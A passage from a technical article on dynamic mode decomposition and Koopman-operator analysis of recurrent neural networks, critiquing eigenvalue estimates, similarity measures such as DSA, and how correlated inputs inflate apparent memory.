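[g(t), g(t+1), …, g(t+d−1)]ᵀ,

and the next column starts one step later. A matrix built this way is a Hankel matrix, and DMD applied to it is Hankel DMD. In an autonomous network, g(t+1) is g(F(h(t))), so each delay adds an observable that the network itself has produced.

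Suppose one records only h₂ in the two-unit network, starting from (1, 1). The values are 1, 1.5, 1.56, 1.436 and so on, and they satisfy

h₂(t+2) = 1.31 h₂(t+1) − 0.405 h₂(t).

The eigenvalues are 0.81 and 0.5, the solutions of z² = 1.31 z − 0.405. Two delays are therefore enough to find both from one unit. The eigenvalue 0.9 is missing because h₂ depends on h₁ only through its square.

In *Ergodic theory, Dynamic Mode Decomposition and Computation of Spectral Properties*, Arbabi and Mezić prove that Hankel DMD converges to the true eigenvalues as the recording gets longer. They assume that the system is ergodic, meaning that one long trajectory visits every part of the attractor in the right proportions. Most of their results also assume that the measured quantity belongs to a finite-dimensional invariant subspace. A network that settles at a fixed point is trivially ergodic there because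 every observable is constant and the only eigenvalue is 1. Its decaying components appear only as it approaches the fixed point, so estimating them requires many short recordings rather than one long one.

The window needs at least as many delays as the measured signal has components. Extra delays add eigenvalues whose values depend on noise or rounding. Long windows also leave few pairs in short sequences, so a 20-word sentence with 10 delays gives only 10 pairs. Pooling sentences requires dropping any window that spans two of them.

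### Choosing a dictionary

Polynomials are the simplest nonlinear choice, but their number grows quickly. For 256 units there are 33,153 monomials up to degree two and about 2.9 million up to degree three. Reducing the state to 10 dimensions first cuts the count up to degree three to 286, but it may discard a low-variance direction that carries the slowest memory. *Variable projection methods for an optimized dynamic mode decomposition* (2017) warns that the choice of where to truncate the decomposition can significantly change the eigenvalues and modes.

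Radial functions depend only on the distance from a chosen centre, and analysts usually place the centres among the recorded states. Mezić and colleagues compared polynomial and radial dictionaries on a damped Duffing oscillator. The polynomial model was least accurate in two corners of the region, where the fourth-order terms are largest, and the radial model was least accurate in the gaps between training points.

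They also looked for the discontinuous eigenfunction that distinguishes the two wells. None of their dictionaries contained a discontinuous function, but the sign of a continuous approximation still identified the basins. This took 10,000 samples. Of the 600 eigenvalues from the radial dictionary, only 75 were larger than 0.01.

Bolager and colleagues use randomly chosen tanh units as the dictionary. For each unit they draw two recorded states, a and b, and set its weights to a multiple of (b − a)/|b − a|², so the unit is steeper when the states are closer. They favour pairs that the dynamics move apart, so many of the steep units should lie where nearby states evolve differently, such as at the boundary between two memories.

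A neural network can also learn the dictionary. Minimising the ordinary fitting error, |ψ(h(t+1)) − K̂ψ(h(t))|², is risky because shrinking every observable reduces the error without improving the model. *Temporal Forward-Backward Consistency, Not Residual Error, Measures the Prediction Accuracy* (Haseli and Cortés, 2022) shows more generally that two dictionaries spanning the same subspace can have different errors even though they make the same predictions.

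### Why a larger dictionary can be worse

Mezić and colleagues took their earlier example from *Invariance Proximity* (Haseli and Cortés, 2023). In it, adding x₂² to the dictionary 1, x₁, x₂, x₁² raises the worst-case relative error from 4.8% to 82.3%. The next value of x₂ is 0.4 (sin x₂ + x₁²) + 0.01 x₂². The dictionary without x₂² is nearly closed under the dynamics, because sin x₂ is nearly proportional to x₂ on the interval from −1 to 1 and the last term is small. Once x₂² is added, the model must also predict the square of the next value of x₂, which contains a multiple of x₁² sin x₂, and no linear combination of the five functions is close to that product.

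The worst case is a combination of x₂² with the other four functions, chosen so that the predictable parts of its next value cancel. The projection loses the entire product, which makes up about two-thirds of the squared size of what remains. The square root of that share is about 0.82.

Haseli and Cortés also ran both models for ten steps from 100 random starting states. The smaller dictionary predicted its own functions much more accurately, and its errors varied less. This is consistent with the convergence theorems, which concern the limit as the dictionary grows indefinitely. Adding a particular function to a finite dictionary can still make its predictions worse.

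### Spurious eigenvalues, noise and unstable eigenvectors

Even in that limit, the predictions can converge without the eigenvalues converging. *Beyond expectations* (2023) describes spurious eigenvalues that accumulate even as the dictionary grows. An eigenvalue that passes the usual check of surviving in a larger dictionary may therefore still be spurious. The fitted matrix can also miss parts of the true spectrum.

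Noise in the measurements makes memories look shorter. Dawson and colleagues derived the approximate average effect,

E[A_measured] ≈ A (I − N (XXᵀ)⁻¹),

where N is the expected value of the noise matrix times its transpose. With a single variable, the eigenvalue shrinks by the ratio of noise variance to signal variance. If the true eigenvalue is 0.999 and the noise has 1% of the signal's variance, the estimate is about 0.989, and the memory horizon falls from about 4,600 steps to 417. More data doesn't help, because it reduces the random error and leaves the bias.

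The bias arises because least squares allows for errors in Y but treats X as exact. Dawson and colleagues propose three remedies. The first subtracts the bias, which requires knowing the size of the noise. The second, total least squares, allows for errors in both matrices. The third also fits the dynamics backward in time. Noise shrinks the forward estimate of λ and the backward estimate of 1/λ by about the same factor, so dividing the forward estimate by the backward one cancels the bias and gives λ². Hidden states read directly from software contain only rounding error, so this problem mainly affects neural recordings and heavily compressed states.

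Eigenvalues can also be very sensitive to small errors in the fitted matrix. The matrix with rows (0.9, 1) and (0, 0.9) has only one eigenvalue, 0.9. If the fit replaces the zero with 0.01, the eigenvalues become 1.0 and 0.8, and a memory of 44 steps appears to last forever. This sensitivity arises when eigenvectors are nearly parallel, which is possible only in non-normal matrices, those without a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors. *Challenges in Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (2021) found DMD quite sensitive to non-normality in simulations.

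Nearly parallel modes also cause problems, because expressing a state through them takes huge coefficients that almost cancel. *A data driven Koopman-Schur decomposition for computational analysis of nonlinear dynamics* (2023) avoids this by using perpendicular vectors, chosen so that the fitted matrix becomes triangular. The calculation is stable, but the components then influence one another, so they can no longer be followed separately.

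### Testing eigenvalues and subspaces

Colbrook and Townsend (2021), in *Rigorous data-driven computation of spectral properties of Koopman operators for dynamical systems*, introduced residual DMD to detect spurious eigenvalues. It measures how badly each candidate fails the eigenfunction equation:

res² = Σ |φ(h(t+1)) − λφ(h(t))|² / Σ |φ(h(t))|².

The analyst then discards every candidate whose residual exceeds a chosen tolerance. In the two-unit recording from (1, 1), the eigenvalue 0.9 has a residual of zero and the spurious 0.63 has a residual of 0.41, so any tolerance below 0.41 keeps the first and discards the second.

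A residual of ε guarantees only that the error after n steps is at most of order nε. With a residual of 0.01, the bound becomes useless after about 100 steps, so it can't support a claim that a component lasts 1,000 steps. Discarding candidates with large residuals doesn't recover missing eigenvalues. To find those, Colbrook and colleagues scan a grid of values of λ and look for the smallest residual that the dictionary allows at each one.

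The test also fails when the dictionary has as many independent functions as there are recorded pairs, because the matrix then fits every pair exactly and all the residuals are zero. Colbrook and colleagues therefore choose the dictionary using one set of data and compute the residuals on another. For recurrent networks, holding out whole sequences makes sense because neighbouring steps of a sequence are often nearly identical.

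Invariance proximity is the worst-case relative error behind the 4.8% and 82.3% figures. Haseli and Cortés proved that it equals the sine of the largest angle between the subspace and its image under the Koopman operator. One can compute it from data by fitting one matrix forward in time, K̂_f, and another backward, K̂_b. If the subspace is invariant and the operator is invertible on it, the two matrices are inverses of each other. In general,

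invariance proximity = √(largest eigenvalue of I − K̂_f K̂_b).

For h₁ and h₂ in the recording from (1, 1), invariance proximity is 66%, even though h₁ alone is a perfect eigenfunction. A poor subspace may therefore still contain a good eigenfunction. Invariance proximity tests whether a model can predict everything in its dictionary, while the residual tests one eigenvalue at a time.

Conradie, Boullé and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Koopman Operator Learning*, use all the angles to decide which directions to keep. They fitted 100 polynomials to 1,000 samples from a damped Duffing oscillator and found that about 60 directions had small angles. When they kept only the directions with angles below 0.01, they predicted the position better than with a singular value decomposition that kept the same number of directions, especially over the first few steps. The singular value decomposition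 ranks directions by how much they vary, which may not match how predictable they are.

For a delay dictionary, the operator maps each delayed measurement to the next one in the window, except the last, which it maps outside the dictionary. Every angle except the largest is therefore zero, so a low average angle is not evidence that a delay model is accurate.

### Free-running prediction and the no-change baseline

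A one-step test gives the model the true state before every prediction, while a free-running test gives it only the starting state and then applies K̂ repeatedly, so errors can accumulate. *Learning Stable Koopman Embeddings for Identification and Control* (2024) bounds the accumulated error by Cε/(1 − ρ), where ε is the largest one-step error, ρ < 1 is the largest eigenvalue modulus and C is a constant that depends on the matrix. The factor 1/(1 − ρ) is 10 for ρ = 0.9 and 1,000 for ρ = 0.999. A one-step test is therefore least informative for networks with long memories, where ρ is close to 1.

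With 25 training pairs from the Duffing oscillator, Mezić and colleagues found that polynomials up to degree four had a lower average one-step error than 100 radial functions or 100 random waves, but predicted poorly over longer runs. The one-step error measured only position and velocity. The model also has to predict its higher-order terms, and errors in those terms affect position and velocity at later steps.

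Repeated steps also break the relations between observables. The predicted value of h₁² may no longer equal the square of the predicted h₁, and may even be negative. A common repair is reprojection, which means reading out the predicted state and recomputing the whole dictionary from it. Mezić and colleagues did this every four steps, and Bolager and colleagues do it at every step. Reprojection can improve forecasts, but it makes the model nonlinear, so the eigenvalues of K̂ no longer determine the model's long-run behaviour, and a test of the spectrum should therefore omit it.

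Any prediction error also needs a baseline. For a slowly changing state, the natural one is the forecast that the state does not change. A score for predictions k steps ahead is

1 − Σ |h(t+k) − ĥ(t+k)|² / Σ |h(t+k) − h(t)|²,

where ĥ is the model's free-running prediction. A perfect model scores 1, and a model no better than the baseline scores 0.

Suppose a network has a single component with an eigenvalue of 0.999, and the fitted model estimates it as 0.99. The model's one-step error is only 0.9% of the state, but a forecast of no change is off by only 0.1%. After 500 steps, the component is at 61% of its starting size. The model predicts 0.7%, which is further off than the no-change forecast of 100%.

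Naiman and Azencot check their fitted matrices by predicting one step ahead from the true state and dividing the squared error by the squared size of the state. By that measure, the model with eigenvalue 0.99 would have an error below 0.0001.

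## What the spectrum showed in trained networks when inputs were left out

Naiman and Azencot believe they were the first to use Koopman methods to understand trained neural networks. Their method, Koopman Analysis of Neural Networks (KANN), applies DMD to the hidden states after a singular value decomposition, and they call the fitted matrix C. They applied it to a network that classifies film reviews, one that reconstructs heartbeats and one that copies digits.

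KANN uses only the networks' hidden states and discards their inputs. Naiman and Azencot justify this by treating the input sequence as the output of an unknown dynamical system, u(t+1) = S(u(t)), and the hidden states as measurements of that system. They stress that S is not the network's own rule F. On this reading, the eigenvalues of C describe the system that generates the inputs, yet Naiman and Azencot also conclude that C represents "the neural network at hand". The assumption is strong for text, since one word rarely determines the next.

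### Four slow components in a film-review network

The first network was the 256-unit GRU mentioned earlier, trained for five epochs on the IMDB film reviews. It classified about 87% of the test reviews correctly. The matrix fitted to 64 of those reviews had four eigenvalues with a modulus above 0.99. The horizons below use ε = 0.01.

| Eigenvalue | Memory horizon | Share left after 1,000 steps |
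|---|---|---|
| 0.9999 | about 46,000 steps | 90% |
| 0.9965 | about 1,300 steps | 3% |
| 0.9942 ± 0.0035i | about 800 steps | 0.3% |

Naiman and Azencot note in the preprint that fewer than 2% of the reviews reach 800 words. All four components could therefore carry information from the start of almost any review to its end. The complex pair hardly oscillates, since a full cycle would take about 1,800 steps and the pair would have decayed almost completely by then.

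They contrast these four components with the single dominant one that Maheswaranathan and colleagues had found, and conclude that the line attractor is really a higher-dimensional surface. Much of the contrast depends on the cutoff. The second and third components in the earlier LSTM lasted about 100 words, which corresponds to an eigenvalue of 0.990, the threshold for inclusion here. Both analyses found one component far slower than the rest.

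### Padding and the eigenvalue near 1

Over 98% of the reviews have fewer than 800 words, so padding them with zeros to 1,000 steps added at least 200 steps to nearly all of them, and probably far more to a typical review. The network therefore likely received a constant input during much of the recording.

Under a constant input a GRU is autonomous, so these steps are the ones to which the classical theory applies. They are also the least informative about reading. If the padding came after the text, the state would drift toward rest and stay there. As in the earlier single-unit example, DMD without a constant term would then give an eigenvalue of about 1. The value 0.9999 may therefore describe a network waiting at the end of a review rather than one remembering its beginning. (If the software simply recorded zeros after the last word, those steps would have no effect on the fit.)

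Two further fits would help settle the matter, one without the padded steps and one with the constant function added to the dictionary. Naiman and Azencot report neither. They do report that replacing the singular vectors with principal components changes the dominant eigenvalues by only 0.003 on average. This is a weak test, because any complete set of perpendicular coordinates gives exactly the same eigenvalues, so only the choice of which coordinates to drop can change them.

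### Which words move the components

To find out what the components do, Naiman and Azencot evaluated each estimated eigenfunction φⱼ after every word and shaded the word according to |φⱼ(h)|, which they call the projection magnitude. The first two components together highlighted positive words such as "amazing" and "special", and the complex pair highlighted negative ones such as "mess", "waste" and "muddled". The shading missed some words, including "good" in their positive example. In reviews selected for containing "not bad" or "not good", the eighth component highlighted phrases such as "not bad", "terribly wrong" and "quite ok".

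These highlights conflict with the eigenvalues if one takes the autonomous model literally. An eigenfunction with eigenvalue 0.9965 shrinks by 0.35% at every step, whatever the network is reading, so no word could stand out. When φⱼ jumps at "amazing", the equation φ(h(t+1)) = λφ(h(t)) has failed, and it has failed because of the input. A model with a term for the word fits the highlights better:

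φⱼ(h(t+1)) = λⱼ φⱼ(h(t)) + push from the current word.

This is the line-attractor account, in which each word changes φⱼ and the eigenvalue determines how slowly that change fades. The shading shows the level of φⱼ rather than each word's contribution to it. At an eigenvalue of 0.9965, 97% of a change remains ten words later, so the neutral words after "amazing" should be shaded almost as strongly as "amazing" itself. If the shading drops immediately, the component fades much faster than its eigenvalue implies.

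Naiman and Azencot also tested the highlighting over the whole test set. They used a simple word-counting model to label words as positive or negative, then counted how many coincided with a magnitude of at least 0.5. This was true of 62.3% of positive words and 74.0% of negative ones, compared with 62% and 55% for a plain recurrent network and 76% and 83% for an LSTM. They treat anything above 50% as support, but they don't give the share of neutral words that pass the same threshold, which is the right comparison. That share could be high when the components change slowly.

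In a further check, they passed the network's readout only the part of each state that belonged to the first two components, then only the part that belonged to the complex pair. The output was below 0.5 for every review in the batch in the first case and above 0.5 for every review in the second, which they call perfect correspondence. This shows that the two pairs favour opposite labels. However, each pair gives the same label whether the review is favourable or not, so the test provides no evidence that either pair keeps a running count.

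None of this establishes that the network uses the components. A word can coincide with a large φⱼ because both depend on something else in the hidden state. An ablation would test this more directly by removing one component partway through a review, running the real network on the rest, and checking whether its classification changes. Naiman and Azencot don't report such an experiment.

### Components that match parts of a heartbeat

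The analysis of the second network came closer to an intervention. This network was an autoencoder, trained to compress a signal and then reconstruct it. An LSTM with 64 units read a recording of one heartbeat, 140 samples long, and a second LSTM reconstructed the beat from the first one's state. Naiman and Azencot trained the pair on normal beats only and classified a beat as abnormal when the reconstruction error exceeded 26. This method was 98.6% accurate on the test set.

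The researchers took the final hidden states of 64 normal beats, kept only the part belonging to one complex pair of eigenvectors, and ran the decoder on the result. Four pairs each reproduced a different feature of the beat. The researchers repeated the procedure with ordinary principal components and with kernel PCA, a nonlinear version. The table gives the distance between each feature and the closest reconstruction from each method, so lower is better.

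| Feature of the beat | Koopman pairs | Principal components | Kernel PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum near sample 3 | 0.03 | 1.58 | 0.08 |
| Samples 35 to 75 | 0.51 | 1.22 | 1.10 |
| Maximum at sample 103 | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| Smaller peak at sample 133 | 0.09 | 1.17 | 0.72 |

The Koopman pairs did best on all four. This is better evidence than the shaded words, since the decoder ran on the altered states and produced a recognisable part of the signal. But the printed formula oddly takes the absolute value of every entry in the matrix that projects onto a pair. For a complex-conjugate pair that matrix is already real, so this step only makes its negative entries positive, and the decoder then receives something other than the pair's share of the state.

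Naiman and Azencot picked these pairs because the states had large projections onto them, not because their eigenvalues were close to 1, so the result concerns patterns in the state more than memory. In the preprint, they had ranked the eigenvectors of a similar network by eigenvalue and interpreted them differently. The slowest-decaying eigenvectors had eigenvalues 0.998, 0.994 ± 0.016i and 0.988 ± 0.057i. Decoding the first eigenvector gave almost the same beat as decoding a state of all zeros, and decoding the two pairs gave slight deviations from that beat. Naiman and Azencot concluded that the network recognises anomalies by their distance from this standard beat. The last pair rotates once in about 109 steps, not far from the length of the heartbeat the network was receiving, so the rotation may come from the input.

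Naiman and Azencot also compared normal and abnormal beats directly, using the silhouette score, which is near 1 for well-separated groups and near 0 for overlapping ones. The score was low when the states were projected onto five dominant Koopman eigenvectors, and higher for the original states and for five principal components. They infer that the network represents all beats as nearly normal. The simpler explanation is that the five eigenvectors leave out whatever separates the groups, since the original states contain all the information the network has and separate the groups better.

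### How closely the fitted matrices follow the networks

To justify using C in place of the network, Naiman and Azencot used it to predict each state from the true previous state, then averaged the relative squared error over all steps and sequences. They also passed the predicted states to the rest of the network and compared the resulting decisions with the original ones.

| Task | Relative squared error | Typical error as a share of the state's length | Agreement with the network's decisions |
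|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.095 | 31% | over 99% |
| Heartbeats | 0.0056 | 7.5% | over 97% |

The third column is the square root of the second. An error of 0.095 means that the predicted state typically misses the true one by nearly a third of the true state's length after a single step. (A separate comparison of coordinate systems gives 0.0347 for the review task, or about 19%, perhaps from another batch.) Some of the prediction error is unavoidable for any model that isn't given the next word.

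Padding would also lower the average error. If three-quarters of the steps were padding and the matrix predicted those perfectly, the error on the remaining steps would have to average 0.38, or about 62% of the state's length. Separate error figures for text and padding would show how much padding affected the average.

The study doesn't report a comparison between C and a forecast of no change. On the data used for the fit, C's total squared error in the coordinates it uses can't be larger than that of a no-change forecast, because "no change" is one of the matrices that least squares considers, but the size of any improvement is unknown. In the preprint, the leading pattern of activity accounted for about 87% of the variance in the review network, and C multiplied it by 1.005 per step, so the fitted model predicts almost no change in that pattern. C shrank the next two patterns by 22% and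 15% per step.

The agreement of over 99% on reviews is weaker evidence than it looks, because the prediction of the final state starts from the true state one step earlier. By then the network has read all of the review or all but its last word, and one more step seldom changes the network's label. Naiman and Azencot also matched that label on 98% of 16,000 reviews without predicting anything through time. They took the last hidden state's coordinates along the three leading patterns, weighted them by variance and used the sign of the sum.

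The heartbeat figure has a similar weakness because it comes from 145 beats that were all normal. A method that labelled every beat normal would agree with the network whenever the network was right, probably also on around 97% of beats or more.

A free-running test on text would be much harder, and two invented reviews in the supplementary material suggest why. "Not bad and very good" and "very bad and not good" contain the same words in a different order, and both the network and the fitted model classify them correctly. Naiman and Azencot attribute this to the reviews' different first words, which lead to different starting states. But "not good and very bad" begins with the same word as "not bad and very good", so the network is in the same state after the first word of each. A model that runs from that state without inputs must predict the same ending for both. In the preprint, they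 acknowledge the general problem and attribute the drop in accuracy over long linear runs to their method no longer receiving the inputs.

### The copy task

The strongest test of KANN used a task whose inputs are blank most of the time. A network received three digits, then 30 blanks, and had to output the digits at the end, starting when a colon appeared in the input. The network had 48 units, and its hidden-to-hidden weight matrix was orthogonal, which means that it preserves the lengths of vectors. It solved the task perfectly.

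Of the 47 eigenvalues of C, 44 had a modulus within 0.05 of 1. Naiman and Azencot quote a horizon of 418 steps at the looser threshold ε = 0.1, although the task needs a memory of only about 30 steps. C was also close to orthogonal. The network's design favours this but doesn't guarantee it, because the nonlinearity can still shrink the state.

This time the model ran freely from the first three true states, by which point the network had received all the digits, and generated the remaining 33 states by applying C repeatedly. The readout then recovered the answers with more than 80% accuracy. Linearising the network around a fixed point under zero input gave almost no correct answers until the last three true states were available, even though that method receives the inputs. The task requires a blank output for a blank input, so the fixed point has little to do with recalling digits.

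Here an operator fitted without inputs predicted a trained network over many steps and clearly outdid a local analysis. The task suits such an operator unusually well because the input is constant during the long delay, which makes the network autonomous there. The colon that signals the network to answer also arrives at the same step in every sequence, so the operator can reproduce its effect as if it came from the network's own dynamics. If the delay had a random length, a variation Naiman and Azencot don't report, no model that ignores inputs could predict when the network starts answering.

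In the preprint, a plain recurrent network and a GRU also exceeded 95% accuracy on the copy task, but their fitted matrices had eigenvalues with a modulus above 1. A GRU's hidden state normally stays between −1 and 1, so no linear measurement of it can grow without limit. Such eigenvalues can reflect growth over the task's 36 steps or an error in the fit, but not the network's long-run behaviour.

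### Comparing networks by their operators

Naiman and Azencot found that different architectures could solve the same task with rather different spectra. On film reviews, most eigenvalues of the plain recurrent network had a modulus of about 1, while those of the LSTM and GRU mostly decayed. They later compared only the dominant eigenvalues and found them similar. Deciding whether two networks work in the same way requires a measure that uses the whole fitted operator.

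In *Beyond Geometry*, Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues (2023) proposed such a measure, Dynamical Similarity Analysis (DSA). Earlier measures compared the shapes that hidden states trace out. One of them, Procrustes analysis, rotates or reflects one set of states to bring it as close as possible to the other, then measures the remaining distance. But two networks can trace similar shapes while following different rules, or different shapes while following the same rule.

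DSA compares the rules. It first fits a matrix to each network by Hankel DMD, after rescaling the main directions in which the windows vary to equal variance. With matrices A₁ and A₂ for the two networks, the distance is

d(A₁, A₂) = min over Q of ‖A₁ − Q A₂ Q⁻¹‖,

where Q is any rotation or reflection and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Q appears twice because a change of coordinates affects both the current state and the next one. Suppose A₁ has 0.9 and 0.5 on its diagonal, and A₂ has 0.5 and 0.9. Subtracting one from the other gives a distance of 0.57. Swapping the two coordinates brings it to zero, as it should, because the networks differ only in how someone numbered their units. DSA also has an angular version, which runs from 0 to π.

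In their main test, Ostrow and colleagues trained 240 networks of 50 units on the three-bit memory task from Sussillo and Barak. The networks differed in design, activation function, learning rate and random starting weights, but in all of them the eight stable states lay at the corners of a cube. They recorded the networks on the same 64 input sequences, reduced each network's recordings to 10 dimensions, and fitted matrices of rank 100 with 75 delays. Procrustes analysis grouped the networks by design, and a simple classifier could recover the design and activation function from the distances. The DSA distances were close to zero, and the classifier did little better than guessing when it used them.

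A measure that found everything similar would pass that test too, so DSA must also distinguish systems with different dynamics. Ostrow and colleagues simulated 100 each of three kinds of noisy system: one with two stable states, one with a line attractor and one with a single stable state. They chose the inputs so that the average trajectories were indistinguishable. Procrustes analysis on those averages couldn't separate the three kinds, but a classifier using DSA distances separated them almost perfectly. The noise helps because it keeps pushing the state off its average path, and how the state returns depends on the recurrent dynamics.

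A third experiment used a ring attractor, a network whose stable states form a closed loop and which can track the direction an animal is facing. When Ostrow and colleagues bent the loop without breaking it, the angular distance from the original stayed between 0.05 and 0.12. They also started with a network whose stable states formed an open line and gradually joined the ends of the line. The distance remained near zero until the loop was almost closed, then jumped to nearly π/2. In this case, the DSA distance changed much more when the line became a loop than when the loop was bent.

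### What a DSA distance can establish

Ostrow and colleagues describe DSA as measuring how far two systems are from being conjugate. Two systems are conjugate if relabelling the states of one turns its rule into the rule of the other. In *Beyond DSA*, Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026) show that the measure can rate conjugate systems as different, because a valid relabelling need not correspond to a rotation. It can also rate systems that are not conjugate as the same, because some rotations correspond to no valid relabelling.

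Two linear networks illustrate the first problem. In one, h₁ is multiplied by 0.9 and h₂ by 0.5 at each step. The other is the same except that h₂ also feeds into h₁, so h₁(t+1) = 0.9 h₁(t) + h₂(t). Replacing h₁ with h₁ + 2.5 h₂ turns the second network into the first, so they are conjugate. But the distance formula gives 0.85 when applied directly to their matrices, because this change of coordinates is a shear, not a rotation. DSA's rescaling step removes the discrepancy if the two recordings follow matching trajectories and the fit keeps every direction. It can't do this in general for nonlinear changes of coordinates.

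Godara and colleagues tested nonlinear systems using the logistic map, x(t+1) = k x(t)(1 − x(t)), at ten values of k that produced behaviour ranging from a single resting state to chaos. They stretched the coordinate of one copy of each system by a known smooth function, which leaves the dynamics conjugate to the original. A measure of conjugacy should give the same distances between systems before and after the stretch. DSA's distances changed, while those from the group's alternative, Conjugacy-based Similarity Analysis, kept the original pattern. This alternative searches only among alignments that come from an actual relabelling of states. It had an advantage in this test because the group gave it a family of relabellings that included the correct one.

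The opposite failure occurs even with exact operators. Some random-looking systems that aren't conjugate have Koopman operators that match perfectly under the infinite-dimensional equivalent of a rotation. A small DSA distance is therefore evidence that the fitted operators are similar, but other evidence is needed to show that the computations match. For the memory networks, fixed-point analysis had already provided that evidence by identifying the eight stable states. The distance also depends on choices made during fitting. *Comparing noisy neural population dynamics using optimal transport distances* (2024) points out that the delay needs tuning to capture nonlinear dynamics.

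Like KANN, this form of DSA leaves out the inputs. All 240 memory networks received the same pulses, which moved them from one memory to another. Fitting a matrix only to the states counts those moves as part of the network's own dynamics. Some of the similarity between the networks may therefore come from the input sequences they shared, and the experiment doesn't rule this out. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues later added the inputs to the fit in *InputDSA*.

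## How inputs distort the estimated spectrum, and how to detect it

A matrix fitted only to hidden states reflects everything that moves the state, including the inputs. If each input resembles the one before it, the eigenvalues partly reflect that persistence, and a network that forgets quickly appears to have a long memory. Independent inputs can also distort the spectrum if they change how the network updates its state, in which case even a network that never forgets can have a fitted eigenvalue of zero.

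### Correlated inputs and apparent memory

One linear unit with one input is enough to work out the size of the effect:

h(t+1) = a h(t) + b u(t)
u(t+1) = r u(t) + e(t).

The network's eigenvalue is a. The input keeps a fraction r of its value from one step to the next, and e(t) is fresh noise, independent of everything before it. Both a and r lie between −1 and 1, and all averages are zero. Regressing h(t+1) on h(t), which is what DMD does here, gives the slope

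Cov(h(t+1), h(t)) / Var(h) = a + b Cov(u(t), h(t)) / Var(h).

The second term is the bias. It arises because h(t) contains traces of earlier inputs, and those earlier inputs are correlated with u(t).

Once the network has run long enough for its variance to settle, the two update equations determine both quantities. With S for the variance of the input,

Consider a one-unit linear network, h_{t+1} = a h_t + b u_t, with |a| < 1 and b ≠ 0. Its input u is stationary with mean zero, variance S and autocorrelation r^k at lag k, where |r| < 1. In the stationary state, Cov(u, h) = r b S / (1 − a r) and Var(h) = b² S (1 + a r) / ((1 − a²)(1 − a r)), where both variables are taken at the same time step. With enough data, regressing h_{t+1} on h_t alone gives an eigenvalue of a + b Cov(u, h) / Var(h) = (a + r) / (1 + a r), which differs from the true eigenvalue a whenever r ≠ 0.

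Substituting these into the slope gives

a + r (1 − a²) / (1 + a r) = (a + r) / (1 + a r).

Both b and S cancel, so a weak input biases the estimate as much as a strong one, provided that nothing else drives the unit. This result has long been known in econometrics, and *A sharp analysis on the asymptotic behavior of the Durbin-Watson statistic* (Bercu and Proia, 2011) strengthened it by proving that the estimate converges to this value with probability 1 as the recording grows.

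The table shows the effect on a unit with a = 0.5, whose true memory horizon is 7 steps (ε = 0.01, as before).

| Input correlation r | Fitted eigenvalue | Implied memory horizon |
|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | −0.727 | 14 steps |
| −0.5 | 0 | none |
| 0 | 0.5 | 7 steps |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 21 steps |
| 0.9 | 0.966 | 131 steps |
| 0.99 | 0.997 | about 1,375 steps |

White-noise input (r = 0) does not bias the estimate, although the fit needs a constant term if the input has a nonzero average. With r = 0.9, the fit gives a horizon of 131 steps, which is longer than both the network's own horizon of 7 steps and the input's of 44. The exaggeration is much greater when both horizons are long. The fitted eigenvalue falls short of 1 by (1 − a)(1 − r)/(1 + a r), so the two small gaps, 1 − a and 1 − r, multiply. If a and r are both 0.99, the network and the input each have a horizon of 458 steps, but the fit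 implies about 91,000.

Nothing about the fit looks wrong. Bercu and Proia also derived the estimate's sampling variance. For 10,000 steps, their formula gives a standard error of 0.0016 around the false value of 0.966. With independent inputs, it gives 0.0087 around the true value of 0.5, so the biased estimate looks about five times as precise as the unbiased one.

The biased model also predicts well. Its one-step squared error is 7% of the variance of h, against 28% for a model that uses the true eigenvalue and no inputs. The value 0.966 gives the best prediction of the next state from the current one under these inputs, but it is the wrong measure of how long the network's memory lasts. Choosing among fits by prediction error would therefore favour the wrong eigenvalue.

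Words in a review can be correlated even if neighbouring words have little to do with each other, because a favourable review contains more favourable words throughout. Suppose that each word's contribution to the state is the sum of a tone, fixed for the whole review, and an independent part, and that the tone's variance across reviews is 5% of the independent part's variance. In a fit to many long reviews pooled together, a unit with eigenvalue 0.9 then gets a fitted eigenvalue of 0.949, and its estimated horizon rises from 44 words to 87. Naiman and Azencot pooled 64 reviews in this way, but the size of the effect in their network is unknown.

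The distortion is worse at the start of a sequence. Most recurrent networks begin every sequence from the same state, usually zero, so differences between sequences in the first updated state come entirely from the inputs. With a = 0.5 and r = 0.9, a regression across many sequences from the first updated state to the second gives a slope of a + r, or 1.4. The next two steps give 1.11 and 1.02, and the slope then falls below 1. A fit to short sequences may therefore give an eigenvalue above 1 even when the network is stable.

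A periodic input can hide the network's eigenvalue. If u is a pure oscillation, the unit soon oscillates at the same frequency. Fitting two delays to the settled recording then gives a pair of eigenvalues of modulus 1 at the input's frequency, neither of which is a. The heartbeat network's slow rotation may be an example of this.

With many units and inputs, where h(t+1) = A h(t) + B u(t), the fitted matrix becomes

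A + B C_uh C_hh⁻¹,

where C_uh is the covariance between inputs and states and C_hh is the covariance of the states. Any correlation between the current input and the current state can therefore change the eigenvalues. Proctor, Brunton and Kutz (2014), in *Dynamic mode decomposition with control*, give an extreme example, in which a controller sets the input to −h for a variable that would otherwise grow by a factor of 1.5 at every step. The variable halves instead, so a fit to the states alone gives 0.5, and an unstable system appears stable. They introduced DMDc, which adds the recorded inputs to the fit, to deal with this kind of error.

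### Why better estimation does not help

One might hope to remove the bias with a richer dictionary. The first update equation gives b u(t) = h(t+1) − a h(t), and substituting this into the next step eliminates the input:

h(t+2) = (a + r) h(t+1) − a r h(t) + b e(t).

The only remaining disturbance is fresh noise, so a least-squares fit with two delays is unbiased. Its eigenvalues are the solutions of z² = (a + r) z − a r, which are a and r. For the unit in the example, the fit correctly returns 0.5 and 0.9.

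However, we can't use it to determine which eigenvalue belongs to the network, because the equation stays the same if a and r change places. A fast-decaying unit with a = 0.5 and a slow input with r = 0.9 produces hidden states with the same statistics as a unit with a = 0.9 and an input with r = 0.5. No analysis of the hidden states alone can distinguish the two cases, however much data it uses. A dictionary with nonlinear functions also adds eigenvalues that are products, such as 0.45 = 0.5 × 0.9, which belong to neither the network nor the input alone.

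The eigenvalues 0.5 and 0.9 form the spectrum of the network and its input process treated as one autonomous system. Naiman and Azencot assume that a dynamical system generates the inputs, which leads to the same combined spectrum. This assumption may justify fitting a single matrix, but not interpreting every slow eigenvalue as the network's memory.

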